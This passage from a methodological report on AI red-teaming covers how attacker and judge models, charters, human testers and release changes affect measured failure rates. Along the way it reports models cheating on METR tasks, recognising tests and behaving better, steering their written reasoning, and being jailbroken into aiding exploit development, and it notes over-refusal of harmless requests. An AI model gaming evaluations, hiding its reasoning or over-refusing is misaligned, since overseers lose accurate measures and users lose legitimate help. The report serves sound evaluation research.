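| Model | When it attacked | When it judged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.3% | 26.7% |
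| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.7% | 28.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 13.3% | 24.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.8% | 28.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.8% | 21.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 21.1% | 28.1% |

As a control, the researchers sent Kimi a stored set of prompts with no attacker to adapt them. The seven judges found failure rates between 0 and 5.5 percent. Rates in the adaptive pairings ranged from 8.1 to 77.0 percent, so nearly all the failures they reported depended on having an attacker.

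The researchers calculate that the choice of attacker accounts for 73.9 percent of the variation between pairings and the choice of judge for 5.6 percent. The remaining 20.5 percent comes from how particular models worked together and from chance, and the researchers can't separate the two because they ran each pairing only once. Much of the gap between the attacker's share and the judge's is due to GPT-5.5. Without its seven pairings as attacker, the same calculation gives about 40 percent for the attacker and 22 percent for the judge.

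The choice of judge may also affect the results in a way that correcting the judge's errors can't undo. In a separate check, six models reviewed 282 of Kimi's responses and agreed with the original pass or fail verdict 98.9 percent of the time. Yet when GPT-5.5 was the attacker, the failure rate was 27.7 percent with Claude as judge and 77.0 percent with Gemini. Part of the gap may arise because the system uses each verdict to decide what to try next, so an early disagreement between judges can lead to different attacks. Owen could use the formula for judge error to correct the verdicts, but the two sets of conversations would still differ.

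A failure rate that levels off in one long run might level off at a different value in another run of the same pairing. With GPT-5.5 attacking, the running failure rate for each judge moved by no more than 1.5 points between the 225th case and the 285th, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that the rates are stable. But any running average becomes harder to shift as cases accumulate, and the last fifteen of 285 cases can move it by at most about five points.

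The choice of attacker wouldn't matter much if every attacker ranked the models in the same order. Zhang and colleagues used Claude to attack and Gemini to judge throughout their main comparison of seven models. In their experiment on Kimi, that pairing found failures in 9.7 percent of tests, and replacing Claude with GPT-5.5 raised the figure to 77.0 percent. All 49 pairings in that experiment were tested only on Kimi, so it can't show whether changing the attacker would also have changed the ranking.

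The first Petri study tested 14 target models with 25 pairings of auditor and judge. GPT-5 seemed to be better than the other auditors at testing the Claude Sonnet models, so a ranking based on GPT-5 alone might have placed them lower. Anthropic averaged the results over all 25 pairings, which makes the ranking less dependent on any one auditor. It hesitated to call any auditor the best, partly because o4-mini had brought out far more misaligned behaviour than the others under an earlier version of the auditor's instructions.

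### Keeping the tester or replacing it

A thousand runs of one tester can measure very precisely what that tester can find. In Erdem's study, Gemini was the most reliable attacker but read the stolen password file in only 2 runs out of 100, while Qwen, the least reliable, read it in 60. Someone who used only Gemini would have learned little about the damage an attacker could do with that file, however often they repeated the test. Erdem's program kept Qwen's whole conversation history but only the most recent part of Gemini's, which may explain some of the difference.

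Repeated runs can also make coverage look much better than it is. Suppose the refund agent has 50 faults and an AI tester finds the same 20 in each of two runs. Treating the runs as independent testers gives an estimated total of 20 × 20 / 20 = 20 faults, so the tester appears to have found everything when it has found 40 percent. Owen would get a better estimate by using unrelated models.

A tester that never changes also becomes less effective over time. Anthropic notes that an audit can only be as good as its auditor, which may struggle to simulate complicated software. Unrealistic simulations become a bigger problem as the models being tested get better at noticing them. In one early Petri scenario, the messages were dated 2024, which a more recent model might recognise as too old to be real.

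Recent models seem more likely to suspect that they are being tested. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use. If a new release recognises an old auditor and behaves better with it, its score will improve even if its ordinary behaviour hasn't.

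Updating an AI auditor can make its audits harder to tell from real use, and some updates may leave the results largely intact. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor system prompts, tool definitions and code from real use. Their score for how hard an audit is to tell from real use rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent, while the rate at which the target exploited flaws in its coding tasks didn't change significantly. Petri 2.0's changes did affect one of its scores, so each update needs its own check.

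Owen can do that check by keeping the old release running and using the new tester on it. Suppose the old tester found a failure in 20 percent of its sessions on release 1, and the new tester finds one in 30 percent of its sessions on release 2. Release 2 looks worse, but if the new tester finds a failure in 45 percent of its sessions on release 1, then release 2 is better by that tester's standard.

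An evaluator who uses a hosted model as a tester may not always know that it has changed, because providers can alter it without telling customers. Running an open-weight model on their own computers would avoid this problem, though that model would still become outdated like any other.

### Judges from the same family

In the first Petri study, o4-mini as a judge gave consistently low scores for misaligned behaviour, which need not distort a ranking. GPT-5 mostly agreed with the other judges, but it gave lower scores than they did to three models from its own developer, OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini). Anthropic treats this as slight evidence of bias.

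Anthropic has also tested its own models for favouritism by telling them that Claude had written a transcript and checking whether they scored it higher. *Section 4b*, another online summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports measurable favouritism in Haiku 4.5 but a difference of less than 0.2 points out of 10 in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, with Sonnet 4.6 in between. This suggests that the Claude label has little effect on the scores Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview give, but a judge could still be lenient because it shares the target's standards for what is acceptable.

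The problem is probably smaller when a developer compares its own releases, since the judge is related to all of them. It is more serious when ranking different developers, where judges from several model families and a sample of human verdicts would help. Repeated judgements are also useful. When Anthropic had the same model score the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85.

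### People and AI testers on the same systems

In a rough comparison from FAR.AI's security leaderboard, an expert's attacks worked far more often than attacks that software assembled at random. But random assembly is a low standard, and a capable model that learned from the target's answers would presumably do better.

The stronger evidence for AI testers concerns speed. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe an agent built by their company, Dreadnode. After a person describes the goal, the agent chooses attacks, runs them and writes the report. They say this cuts weeks of work to hours, mainly because people don't have to assemble the tools themselves. The agent had a success rate of about 85 percent against Meta's Llama Scout, but that figure alone doesn't show whether a skilled person would have found more failures, or different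 ones.

Some of the best results have come from people and AI working together. The person who classified all five models correctly in the sabotage exercise worked from an AI agent's findings. When Anthropic audited OpenAI's models in 2025, a Claude-based agent produced thousands of simulated conversations, and researchers assessed them using AI summaries and their own reading. Even with the agent, this work was the most labour-intensive part of the assessment.

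The pharmacy could divide the work in a similar way. Marta's time in the call centre led her to try mixed orders, which an AI tester might never have done. Once she has written the idea down as a seed, a model can generate many variations of it, which Anthropic found models do well. Owen could then run the same variations on both releases with a tool such as Bloom, which Anthropic built to measure how often a chosen behaviour occurs and how severe it is.

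## How much results depend on the tester and the charter

A different tester with Owen's refund charter, or Marta with a different charter, might never have tried a mixed order. If the tester and the charter have little effect on results, a change in results probably comes from the system. But if both have a large effect, an organiser who ignores them could conclude that the model has become safer when only the wording of the charter has changed.

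Charters are easier to study than testers, because researchers can give many versions to one AI tester and keep everything else the same.

### Forty-five versions of the instructions

Feffer and colleagues ran such an experiment for their 2026 paper. They had reviewed 228 exercises and methods and identified thirteen ways in which instructions and the arrangements around them differ. The experiment could cover only some of these differences.

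| Ways in which exercises differ | Treatment in the experiment |
|---|---|
| How specific the risk is | The researchers varied it deliberately |
| Length; examples; definitions of harm | The researchers recorded them afterwards |
| The system under attack | Five models took turns |
| Rules about what testers may do | Each version kept those of the original |
| Testers' expertise; their role; the method of evaluation; the format of reports; limits on time and attempts; whether testers work at the same time | The researchers kept them the same |
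| Pay and other incentives | They don't apply to an AI tester |

The researchers started with five sets of instructions for human testers, written by Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail. The broadest version named only the kind of harm, the middle one named a subtype, and the narrowest added one particular harm within that subtype. This produced 45 versions (5 × 3 × 3).

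A small open-weight model then wrote 100 attacks from each version, and an existing automatic method refined them. The researchers tried every attack on five models, for a total of 22,500 attempts, of which 20,812 produced usable responses. Another model scored each response on a ten-point scale, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

| Feature of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
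| Level of detail about the risk | Broadest 18.3%, middle 16.1%, narrowest 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples of what to look for | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The averages for each level of detail combine opposite trends for different types of harm. As the instructions became more specific, the success rate fell from 19.2 to 15.3 percent for harm to autonomy and from 14.6 to 12.5 percent for physical harm. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7 to 16.0 percent and then rose to 22.7. Naming a particular harm gives the attacker a clear target, but the model may be especially resistant to attacks of that kind. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9 percent with the broadest instructions to about 5 percent with the other two levels.

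Examples and definitions both make an abstract risk concrete, but they were associated with opposite results. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker something to imitate, while a formal definition sets a boundary and may make a refusal more likely.

In the same study, the instructions affected the success rate less than the model under attack did. A change of one standard deviation between models multiplied the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by 1.31. A change of the same size multiplied the odds by 1.24 for the kind of harm and by 1.16 for the original set of instructions. Starting from a success rate of 17 percent, each change alone would raise it to about 21, 20 and 19 percent, respectively.

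The 1.16 understates how much the original instructions mattered, because it excludes the effects of examples and definitions. The overall averages imply that two of the five originals contained examples. A rough calculation from the raw rates puts the difference between those two and the other three at about 1.28 on the same scale, nearly as much as a change of model. The order of these figures is uncertain because they come from only five models, three kinds of harm and five originals. All the factors together explained only about 10 percent of the variation in the results, and most of the variation came from differences between individual attacks and from chance.

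More important for anyone comparing systems, the charter did not affect them all equally in this experiment. With the broadest instructions about autonomy, attacks succeeded 26.6 percent of the time on Mistral Small 3.2 and 23.8 percent on the older Mistral 7B v0.1, so the two models looked much alike. With the narrowest instructions, the rates were 21.4 and 9.7 percent, so Mistral Small 3.2 appeared to fail more than twice as often. A buyer would draw different conclusions from the two comparisons, even though each used the same instructions for both models.

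### One judge and no human testers

All the attackers in this experiment were AI models. When the researchers repeated it with a leading commercial model as the attacker, success rates rose but the main patterns stayed the same. The patterns also held when that model was the target, though success rates were lower. People might still respond differently to a charter. An experienced tester may skim it and follow her own ideas, while a beginner may copy its examples closely.

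The results for length, examples and definitions are also weaker evidence than the results for level of detail. The researchers chose the level of detail themselves, but the examples and definitions came with the original instructions, so other differences between those instructions could explain the results. The evidence for definitions is particularly weak (*p* = 0.042).

Another weakness is that a single model judged every response in the main analysis. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight automated judges to the same 1,040 responses from two older Llama models. The measured success rates ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 percent. One judge found Llama 2 more vulnerable, with a success rate of 4.4 percent against 1.9 percent for Llama 3, though that gap could be chance. Another found Llama 3 more vulnerable, with 7.7 percent against 3.5 percent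 for Llama 2. A human annotator found little difference between the two models.

The two judges made mistakes on different topics. One missed many harmful responses to requests for misinformation, and the other flagged refusals that happened to mention bombs. In an experiment on charters, a new charter can send testers to a topic that the judge handles badly, and the judge's mistakes would then look like an effect of the charter.

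Checking for this need not take long. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, so a person could have settled every disagreement by reading the other 112.

### How much people differ

The largest early study of human testers came from Anthropic. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States and collected 38,961 attacks on language models. The instructions were open-ended, with a short list of possible topics. Software assigned each worker a model at random without revealing which one.

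About 50 of the workers made roughly 80 percent of the attacks. Even if the attacks were split equally among those 50 and equally among the rest, an average over all the attacks would depend on individual testers about as much as if only 77 people had contributed equally. The researchers used a model to score how harmful the responses were, then estimated how effective each worker was at drawing out harmful ones. Some workers were clearly better than average and others clearly worse. A few produced large numbers of weak attacks by repeating one request with small changes, which made sense for people paid by the task.

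Ganguli and colleagues' main conclusions about which models were harder to break stayed the same after they accounted for the most prolific workers and for differences in workers' effectiveness, probably partly because of random assignment.

The exercise was less reliable as a guide to what could go wrong, because hundreds of people with the same open charter missed whole areas. The models had been trained on some computer code, but none of the attacks the researchers saw involved writing code. Anthropic's own staff also found successful kinds of attack that don't appear in the dataset.

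They also disagreed about what counted as a success. Three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations and rated the attack on the five-point scale the original tester had used. Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement read like the alpha in the STAR trial, was only 0.32 among the four ratings. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no, and to 0.55 when they also left out the original tester's rating. The last increase is a reason not to rely on testers to judge their own sessions, as Marta judged hers before her debriefing.

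*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports similar differences between people in a later Gray Swan competition, in which 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers warn that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. As in the company's 2025 competition, participants chose how to divide their time between anonymous models. Differences in who attacked which model are unlikely to explain all of a seventeenfold gap in success rates, but they could explain a small gap between two models in the middle of the ranking.

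An average can also hide what the best testers can do. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which only three people tried all 29 scenarios in one comparison. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, yet at least one participant succeeded in each scenario.

Results also depend on how testers work. On an online platform with 30 challenges, automated attempts succeeded 69.5 percent of the time and manual ones 47.6 percent, according to *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025). Only 5.2 percent of users automated their attempts, and they may have been more skilled than the rest, so automation probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

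Bozdemir and colleagues also found that some participants took far longer than others to solve their first challenge, and interpreted this as a divide between experienced practitioners and newcomers. That is plausible, but the time needed to solve a challenge depends so much on luck that a few very long times don't prove there are two groups.

Small exercises with human testers are harder to interpret. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, gave 20 people 45 minutes each. The participants made 82 attempts, of which 52 succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were ambiguous. The success rate is 63 percent if the ambiguous attempts count as failures and 80 percent if they count as successes. Anthropic's crowdworkers had reported success about 35 percent of the time, but the models, instructions and judges also differed, so nobody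 can tell how much of the gap comes from the testers.

### Scripts against free exploration

Software researchers have separated some of these influences by comparing exploratory and scripted testing of the same program in controlled trials.

*Are Test Cases Needed?* (Itkonen and Mäntylä, 2013) describes a trial that the two published with a colleague in 2007, and their replication of it. *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing* (Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues, 2014) reports four similar experiments run later, three with practitioners and one with students. All the testers worked on jEdit, a text editor in which the researchers had planted extra defects. The testers who used scripts wrote their own.

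| Trial | Testers | Time allowed | Defects per tester, exploring | Defects per tester, with scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 79 students, each using both approaches | Two 90-minute sessions; writing the scripts took about seven more hours | 7.04 | 6.37 |
| Replication | 51 students, each using both approaches | No limit | 5.47 | 6.06 |
| Afzal and colleagues | 24 practitioners and 46 students, each using one approach | 90 minutes, including writing the scripts | 8.34 | 1.83 |

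The results seem to conflict mostly because the researchers counted the time spent writing scripts differently. In the first trial, students wrote the scripts at home and spent the whole session running them. They found about as many defects with scripts as without, and the small difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.088). Afzal and colleagues had testers write their scripts during the 90 minutes, which left much less time for finding defects.

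In the replication, students had no time limit. They spent an average of 4.6 hours on exploratory testing and 19.5 hours on scripted testing, including 14.1 hours writing the scripts. Scripted testing did slightly better, but again the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.093). Itkonen and Mäntylä suggest that time pressure harms scripted testing more than exploratory testing.

Exploration is therefore the better choice for a team that has ninety minutes and no scripts. If good scripts already exist, these trials don't clearly show that either approach finds more defects. Scripts produced more false reports in all three cases, though the difference wasn't statistically significant in the experiments by Afzal and colleagues.

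In Developsense's *Defect Detection Efficiency*, testing consultant Michael Bolton criticises the first trial, mainly because the researchers called the two approaches equally efficient without counting the seven hours spent writing the scripted tests. With those hours included, scripted testing took 8.5 hours and exploration 1.5, for about the same number of defects. Itkonen and Mäntylä later included the writing time and found exploration far more efficient in both trials.

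Bolton also objects that most of the testers were novices. He argues that beginner jugglers would probably drop about as many balls as knives, which would reveal little about juggling. He adds that the researchers never debriefed the testers about how they had explored, and that the testers had only one short session, so they could not use what they learned in a later one. He found no mention of training in exploratory testing, but Itkonen and Mäntylä report that the students had attended a lecture on it.

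The later experiments included practitioners as well as students, which partly addresses the objection about novices. The practitioners averaged about four years of testing experience, while the students had a few months. The practitioners found an average of 10.0 defects when exploring and 2.6 with scripts, and the students found 7.5 and 1.4. Experience seems to have helped, but neither difference between the groups was statistically significant, and the approach made a much larger difference than experience did. The researchers had also picked the better students from their course, which may have narrowed the gap.

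These trials can't show how tightly a red team should write its charters. They tested a text editor, which normally does the same thing each time and has a manual describing what it should do. The scripted testers were also following their own ideas, while a tester with a tight charter usually follows someone else's.

### Equal counts, different faults

Similar totals can hide large differences in what testers find. Usability researchers call this the evaluator effect. *The Evaluator Effect* (Hertzum and Jacobsen, 2001) reviewed 11 studies in which several people evaluated the same product with the same method. It measured agreement between two evaluators by dividing the number of problems both found by the number either found. Average agreement ranged from 5 to 65 percent across the studies. Disagreement occurred among experienced evaluators as well as beginners, and over severe problems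 as well as trivial ones.

Rolf Molich organised a series of studies in which professional teams separately evaluated the same product. *Comparative Usability Evaluation* (Molich, Ede and colleagues, 2004) describes one in which nine organisations examined the email service Hotmail and reported 310 different problems. Of these, 232 (75 percent) appeared in only one report, and just two appeared in six or more. The organisations chose their own methods and tasks, much like testers with a freestyle charter.

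Low agreement can arise by chance, even between testers with the same skills and interests. Suppose two equally good testers each find a quarter of a system's failures at random. They will have about 6 percent of the failures in common, and together they will find 44 percent, so their agreement will be only 14 percent. Ana and Ben, the testers from the earlier example, had 6 of 29 failures in common, or 21 percent.

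Luck can explain differences in the number of findings too. In the replication, students found an average of 5.5 of roughly 24 defects when exploring, with a standard deviation of 2.1. If every student had had the same 23 percent chance of finding each defect, luck alone would have produced about the same standard deviation. Skill probably played some part, since students who found more defects with one approach tended to find more with the other. But a tester who reports eight defects is not necessarily better than one who reports four.

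Both software papers cite an earlier review of testing experiments, which concluded that combining testers reveals more faults than combining techniques. Owen would therefore probably learn more from giving Marta's charter to a second tester than from having Marta test again with a new method.

### What the five views gain and lose

This evidence strongly supports the view that unscripted testing can't measure risk. In the experiment on instructions, changing the kind of harm in the charter moved the success rate almost as much as changing the model did, so a report that gives a rate without the charter leaves out much of what produced it. The case against comparisons within one well-run exercise is weaker. Ganguli and colleagues could still tell which models were harder to break, even though their testers were very uneven and their instructions were open.

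That result supports shared rules, provided that organisers also assign testers at random. One shared charter may not be enough, because the gap between the two Mistral models was small under one version of the instructions and large under another, and neither version was wrong. Owen should use several charters for each release and check whether the same release does better under all of them. If not, he can report which kinds of charter the new release did better under, instead of an average that hides the differences.

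In the replication of the software trial, the hours that students spent exploring had almost no correlation with the number of defects they found (0.025). This is another reason not to judge a search by its total hours, although the students reported their own hours and some may have stopped early because they had already found a lot of defects.

The evaluator effect helps estimates based on overlap, because they need testers who find partly different faults. But the examples in a charter may draw all the testers towards the same faults and make the search look more complete than it is.

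Using AI testers removes the differences between people, but Zhang and colleagues found that results depend heavily on which AI does the testing. The charter still affects results, as the experiment on instructions showed using only AI testers. AI testers let an organiser run 45 charters where a human team might manage three, but someone still has to write the charters, and that person's blind spots will affect every run.

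### The missing trial

None of the exercises described here randomly assigned human testers to different charters for the same AI system. Feffer and colleagues say they want their simulations to encourage studies with people, not replace them.

Parts of such a trial already exist. Ganguli and colleagues randomised the models but gave everyone the same instructions. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 remote workers attacked three versions of a system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. Their success rate was 36.2 percent against the original model, 11.7 percent after further training, and 7.1 percent with an added monitor that checked the answers, even though they made more attempts per task against the two stronger versions. A paid group of this size can clearly tell systems apart when the differences are large. But because the study compared systems, it can't show whether different instructions would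 have produced the same gaps.

A trial that varies both the testers' experience and the charter is still missing. An organiser could write four charters that differ only in whether they contain examples and whether they define the harm. Each tester, whether a beginner or experienced, would receive one of the four at random, then test two releases in random order. The same people would judge all the conversations without knowing which charter or release had produced them. Each tester would do at least two sessions on each release, so that the organiser could separate lasting differences in skill from luck.

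Most usefully, the trial would show whether the gap between the releases depends on the charter. If examples raise the success rate by seven points on both releases, organisers can compare the releases with either charter, as long as they use the same one for both. If examples raise it by ten points on one release and not at all on the other, the choice of charter could decide which release looks safer. The trial would also show whether the wording affects experienced testers less than beginners. If it does, organisers could worry less about a charter's exact wording and more about who uses it.

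## Whether results can be compared from one model release to the next

Even with the same testers and charters, the pharmacy could misread a comparison of two releases, because a new release usually brings changes besides any gain in safety. In the first example, the former nurse found nothing wrong with the new chatbot, and the security tester found two new leaks. The pharmacy would have to find out what else changed that month before crediting or blaming the new version.

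### What changes besides safety

The safeguards around a model often change when the model does. OpenAI has strengthened its cybersecurity safeguards with each launch since February 2026. For GPT-5.6 it mainly improved the systems that monitor the model, and for GPT-6 Astra it put more work into the model's own refusals. Sometimes the safeguards change little. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, describes the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as those for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which makes it easier to attribute a difference in results between those releases to the model.

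A release can also become safer by refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the outside evaluator SecureBio found that Astra refused 82.9 percent of the biological requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra answered only 95.3 percent of the harmless requests, down from 99 percent. A tester who counts only harmful answers would record an improvement without noticing that the model had also refused more harmless requests.

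A model's readiness to refuse can vary even within one release. OpenAI trained Astra to behave more cautiously with accounts it considers high-risk. A red-teamer who sends hostile requests all day might therefore be testing a stricter system than a colleague who has just started. An organiser should ask the supplier to keep this setting the same on every test account.

New tools give a system more ways to fail. The pharmacy's chatbot couldn't falsely claim to have started a return until the company let it handle returns. Owen should compare releases on the functions they share and report failures in new functions separately.

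Testers also change, because they learn from earlier work. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and later tested the released version. OpenAI says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that the early access helped CAISI's team understand how the system was built. The team found two security flaws that it first thought no attacker could use, but after more analysis it found a way to exploit them that worked about half the time. The team changed its assessment of how serious the flaws were because it understood the product better.

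A weakness that was already public partly explains why the UK AI Security Institute's expert took 10 minutes to break one system and over 7 hours to break a later one. Rewards can also attract more people to look for jailbreaks. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI launched a bounty programme for universal jailbreaks alongside GPT-5.5, so a rise in reported jailbreaks afterwards wouldn't necessarily mean that the model was weaker than GPT-5.4.

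Finally, the counting rule may be poorly suited to how a new release behaves. The evaluator METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, and normally counts cheating as failure. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated. The estimate was about 11 hours with cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours with cheating counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. The choice of rule would have made little difference to the estimate for a release that rarely cheated.

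### Whether the model recognises a test

Developers check a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects it is being tested, because a release that recognises more tests can look safer than it is. The table shows how often OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such signs.

| Test | Earlier release | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's simulation of its employees' coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.8% | 9.6% |
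| Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage | GPT-5.5: 27.7% | 41.1% |

Apollo used GPT-5.5 for this comparison because it had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. The trend continued with the next public release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) reports more signs of recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

A rough calculation shows how much this could distort a comparison. Suppose two releases misbehave in 20 percent of runs when they don't suspect a test, and never when they do. With Apollo's recognition rates, testers would measure misbehaviour in 14.5 percent of runs for the earlier release and 11.8 percent for the later one. The later release would appear to misbehave almost a fifth less often only because it recognised more tests.

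Recognition of this kind can't explain all of Astra's improvement in the coding simulation. Across 54,218 tasks, a monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduction of 53 percent. Even if suspicion always prevented misbehaviour, the rise in suspicion from 2.8 to 9.6 percent would reduce it by only about 7 percent. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model had voiced suspicion, the reduction was about 57 percent.

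A model might recognise a test without writing anything about it. This is a bigger concern with Astra because it controls its written reasoning much better than earlier releases. When told to reason in a particular style or avoid certain words, it complied in 60.9 percent of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra often suspected it was being tested and the testing lasted only three days.

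Recognition probably matters less when the tester plays an attacker than when the tester plays an ordinary customer. A release that refuses because it has detected a jailbreak will probably also refuse a real criminal who tries the same thing. But few real customers ask for refunds on excluded items again and again in one morning, as Marta did.

### Replaying old findings and looking for new ones

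Replaying saved failures shows whether the developers have fixed them, while fresh exploration shows how easily testers can find new ones. A release can do much better on the saved failures even though new ones are almost as easy to find as before.

Suppose an agent has 200 faults, and a tester has a 5 percent chance of finding each one in a session, so she finds ten on average. The developers then repair 20 reported faults. In a replay, the number of these faults that occur falls from 20 to zero. In a fresh session, the average number the tester finds falls only from ten to nine, because 180 faults remain. If the update also introduces 20 new faults elsewhere, the average returns to ten, while the replay count stays at zero.

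When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, replays of old jailbreaks revealed no material regressions. Previously reported cybersecurity jailbreaks and systematic variations on known attacks produced no working exploits on the company's hacking benchmark. But when OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found more jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and it added defences against them. *The Attacker Moves Second* found that defences which pass fixed tests often fail against attackers who adapt to them.

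Replays also make a new release look better than it is, because testers save only the requests that caused failures. Suppose a tester sends 100 requests to the old release, each with a 10 percent chance of causing a failure. About ten fail, and she saves those. If she then sends each saved request once to an identical copy of that release, only about one will fail again. If she thought the copy was a new release, she would conclude that the developers had fixed nine failures out of ten. She can avoid this mistake by replaying the requests several times on the old release as well.

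A similar problem affects OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts. The models that wrote the prompts had instructions to break earlier GPT models, so GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were likely to do worse on them than Astra, as OpenAI points out. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. This helps to show that Astra learned more than how to refuse particular attacks, but Astra still has the advantage of not having been the original target.

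OpenAI's other jailbreak test is closer to fresh exploration, because the attacking models adapt to each release's answers. Astra did better than earlier releases on this test too, against attackers quite different from the ones in its training. That result is stronger evidence of a general improvement than the result on the fixed set.

### A design for comparing two releases

Fresh exploration needs a careful design because human testers vary so much. Suppose the average number of findings per session differs between testers with a standard deviation of 3, and one tester's sessions differ from each other with a standard deviation of 2. Owen has five testers do two sessions each on one release. The variance of the team's average is

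3²/5 + 2²/10 = 9/5 + 4/10 = 2.2.

If a separate team of five tests the other release, its average has the same variance, so the difference between the two averages has a variance of 4.4 and a standard deviation of √4.4, or about 2.1. If the releases are equally easy to break, the averages will be within 1.96 × 2.1 = 4.1 findings per session of each other 95 percent of the time. Owen should therefore treat any difference smaller than that as noise.

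He can lower the limit considerably by having the same five people test both releases. A tester who usually finds three more failures than average will do so on both, so the differences between testers cancel out. The variance of the difference falls to 4/10 + 4/10 = 0.8, and the limit falls to about 1.75 findings.

| Design | Testers | Sessions in total | Differences below this are noise |
|---|---|---|---|
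| Separate teams of five, two sessions each | 10 | 20 | 4.1 |
| Separate teams of five, ten sessions each | 10 | 100 | 3.8 |
| Separate teams of ten, one session each | 20 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Separate teams of 28, two sessions each | 56 | 112 | 1.74 |
| The same five on both releases, two sessions on each | 5 | 20 | 1.75 |

When a different team tests each release, extra sessions by the same people hardly help, because most of the noise comes from who happens to be on each team. Owen would need 56 testers split into separate teams to match what five can do by testing both releases.

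The lower limit holds only if the change from one release to the other affects every tester's results equally. If an update changes how the chatbot handles medicines but not orders, the former nurse's results may change a lot and the security tester's hardly at all. If the change varies between testers with a standard deviation of 3, the variance increases by 9/5 and the limit rises from 1.75 to about 3.2.

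Owen also won't know the standard deviations in advance. If he estimates them from his five testers' results, the usual small-sample correction raises the limit from 1.75 to about 2.5. Even with known standard deviations, if the true difference were exactly 1.75, the measured difference would exceed the limit only about half the time. The true difference would have to be about 2.9 for Owen to have a 90 percent chance of detecting it.

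**Order.** Testers get better with practice, so it matters which release they test first. Suppose practice lets each tester find one more failure in each session than in the one before. If everyone does two sessions on the old release and then two on the new one, the new release will appear to have two more failures per session even if nothing has changed, which is above the limit of 1.75. In the order old, new, new, old, a steady gain from practice cancels out. Owen can toss a coin for each tester to choose between this order and its reverse.

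A balanced order doesn't stop testers from reusing ideas. If Marta discovers the mixed-order fault on one release, she will naturally try it on the other, so finding it there is more a repeat than a new discovery. Owen should mark such findings and check whether his conclusion changes without them.

A tester who knows that a release is new may search harder for faults, or may go easy on it because colleagues have worked hard on the repairs. Owen should blind the testers by giving the releases neutral names and the same interface. He should also mix the transcripts before handing them to the judges, so that they don't know which release produced each conversation.

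Testers may still recognise a release by its speed or its way of refusing. Owen can ask each tester at the end to guess which release was newer. If the blinding worked, all five would guess correctly only 3 percent of the time. If all five do, he should be more cautious about a small difference between the releases.

The same people can test an old and a new release together only if both are available at the same time. The company should therefore keep a working copy of an old release, including its safeguards, system prompt, tools and test data. If some of the testers have left by the time a later release comes out, the new team can test that release alongside the saved copy.

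Owen could then compare releases 2 and 3 indirectly, using how much each improved on release 1. This is less precise than testing them side by side, because the noise in the two comparisons adds up and raises the limit from 1.75 to about 2.5. It can also be biased. If release 1's weaknesses have become public in the meantime, the new team will find more of them, and release 3 will seem to have improved more than it has. Where possible, Owen should also keep release 2 running and test it directly against release 3.

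Developers already do something similar when they run older models through their latest automated tests. But OpenAI says its figures for previously launched models may come from later versions of those models than the ones it first released. It also warns that scores in earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change.

### Three pairs of consecutive releases

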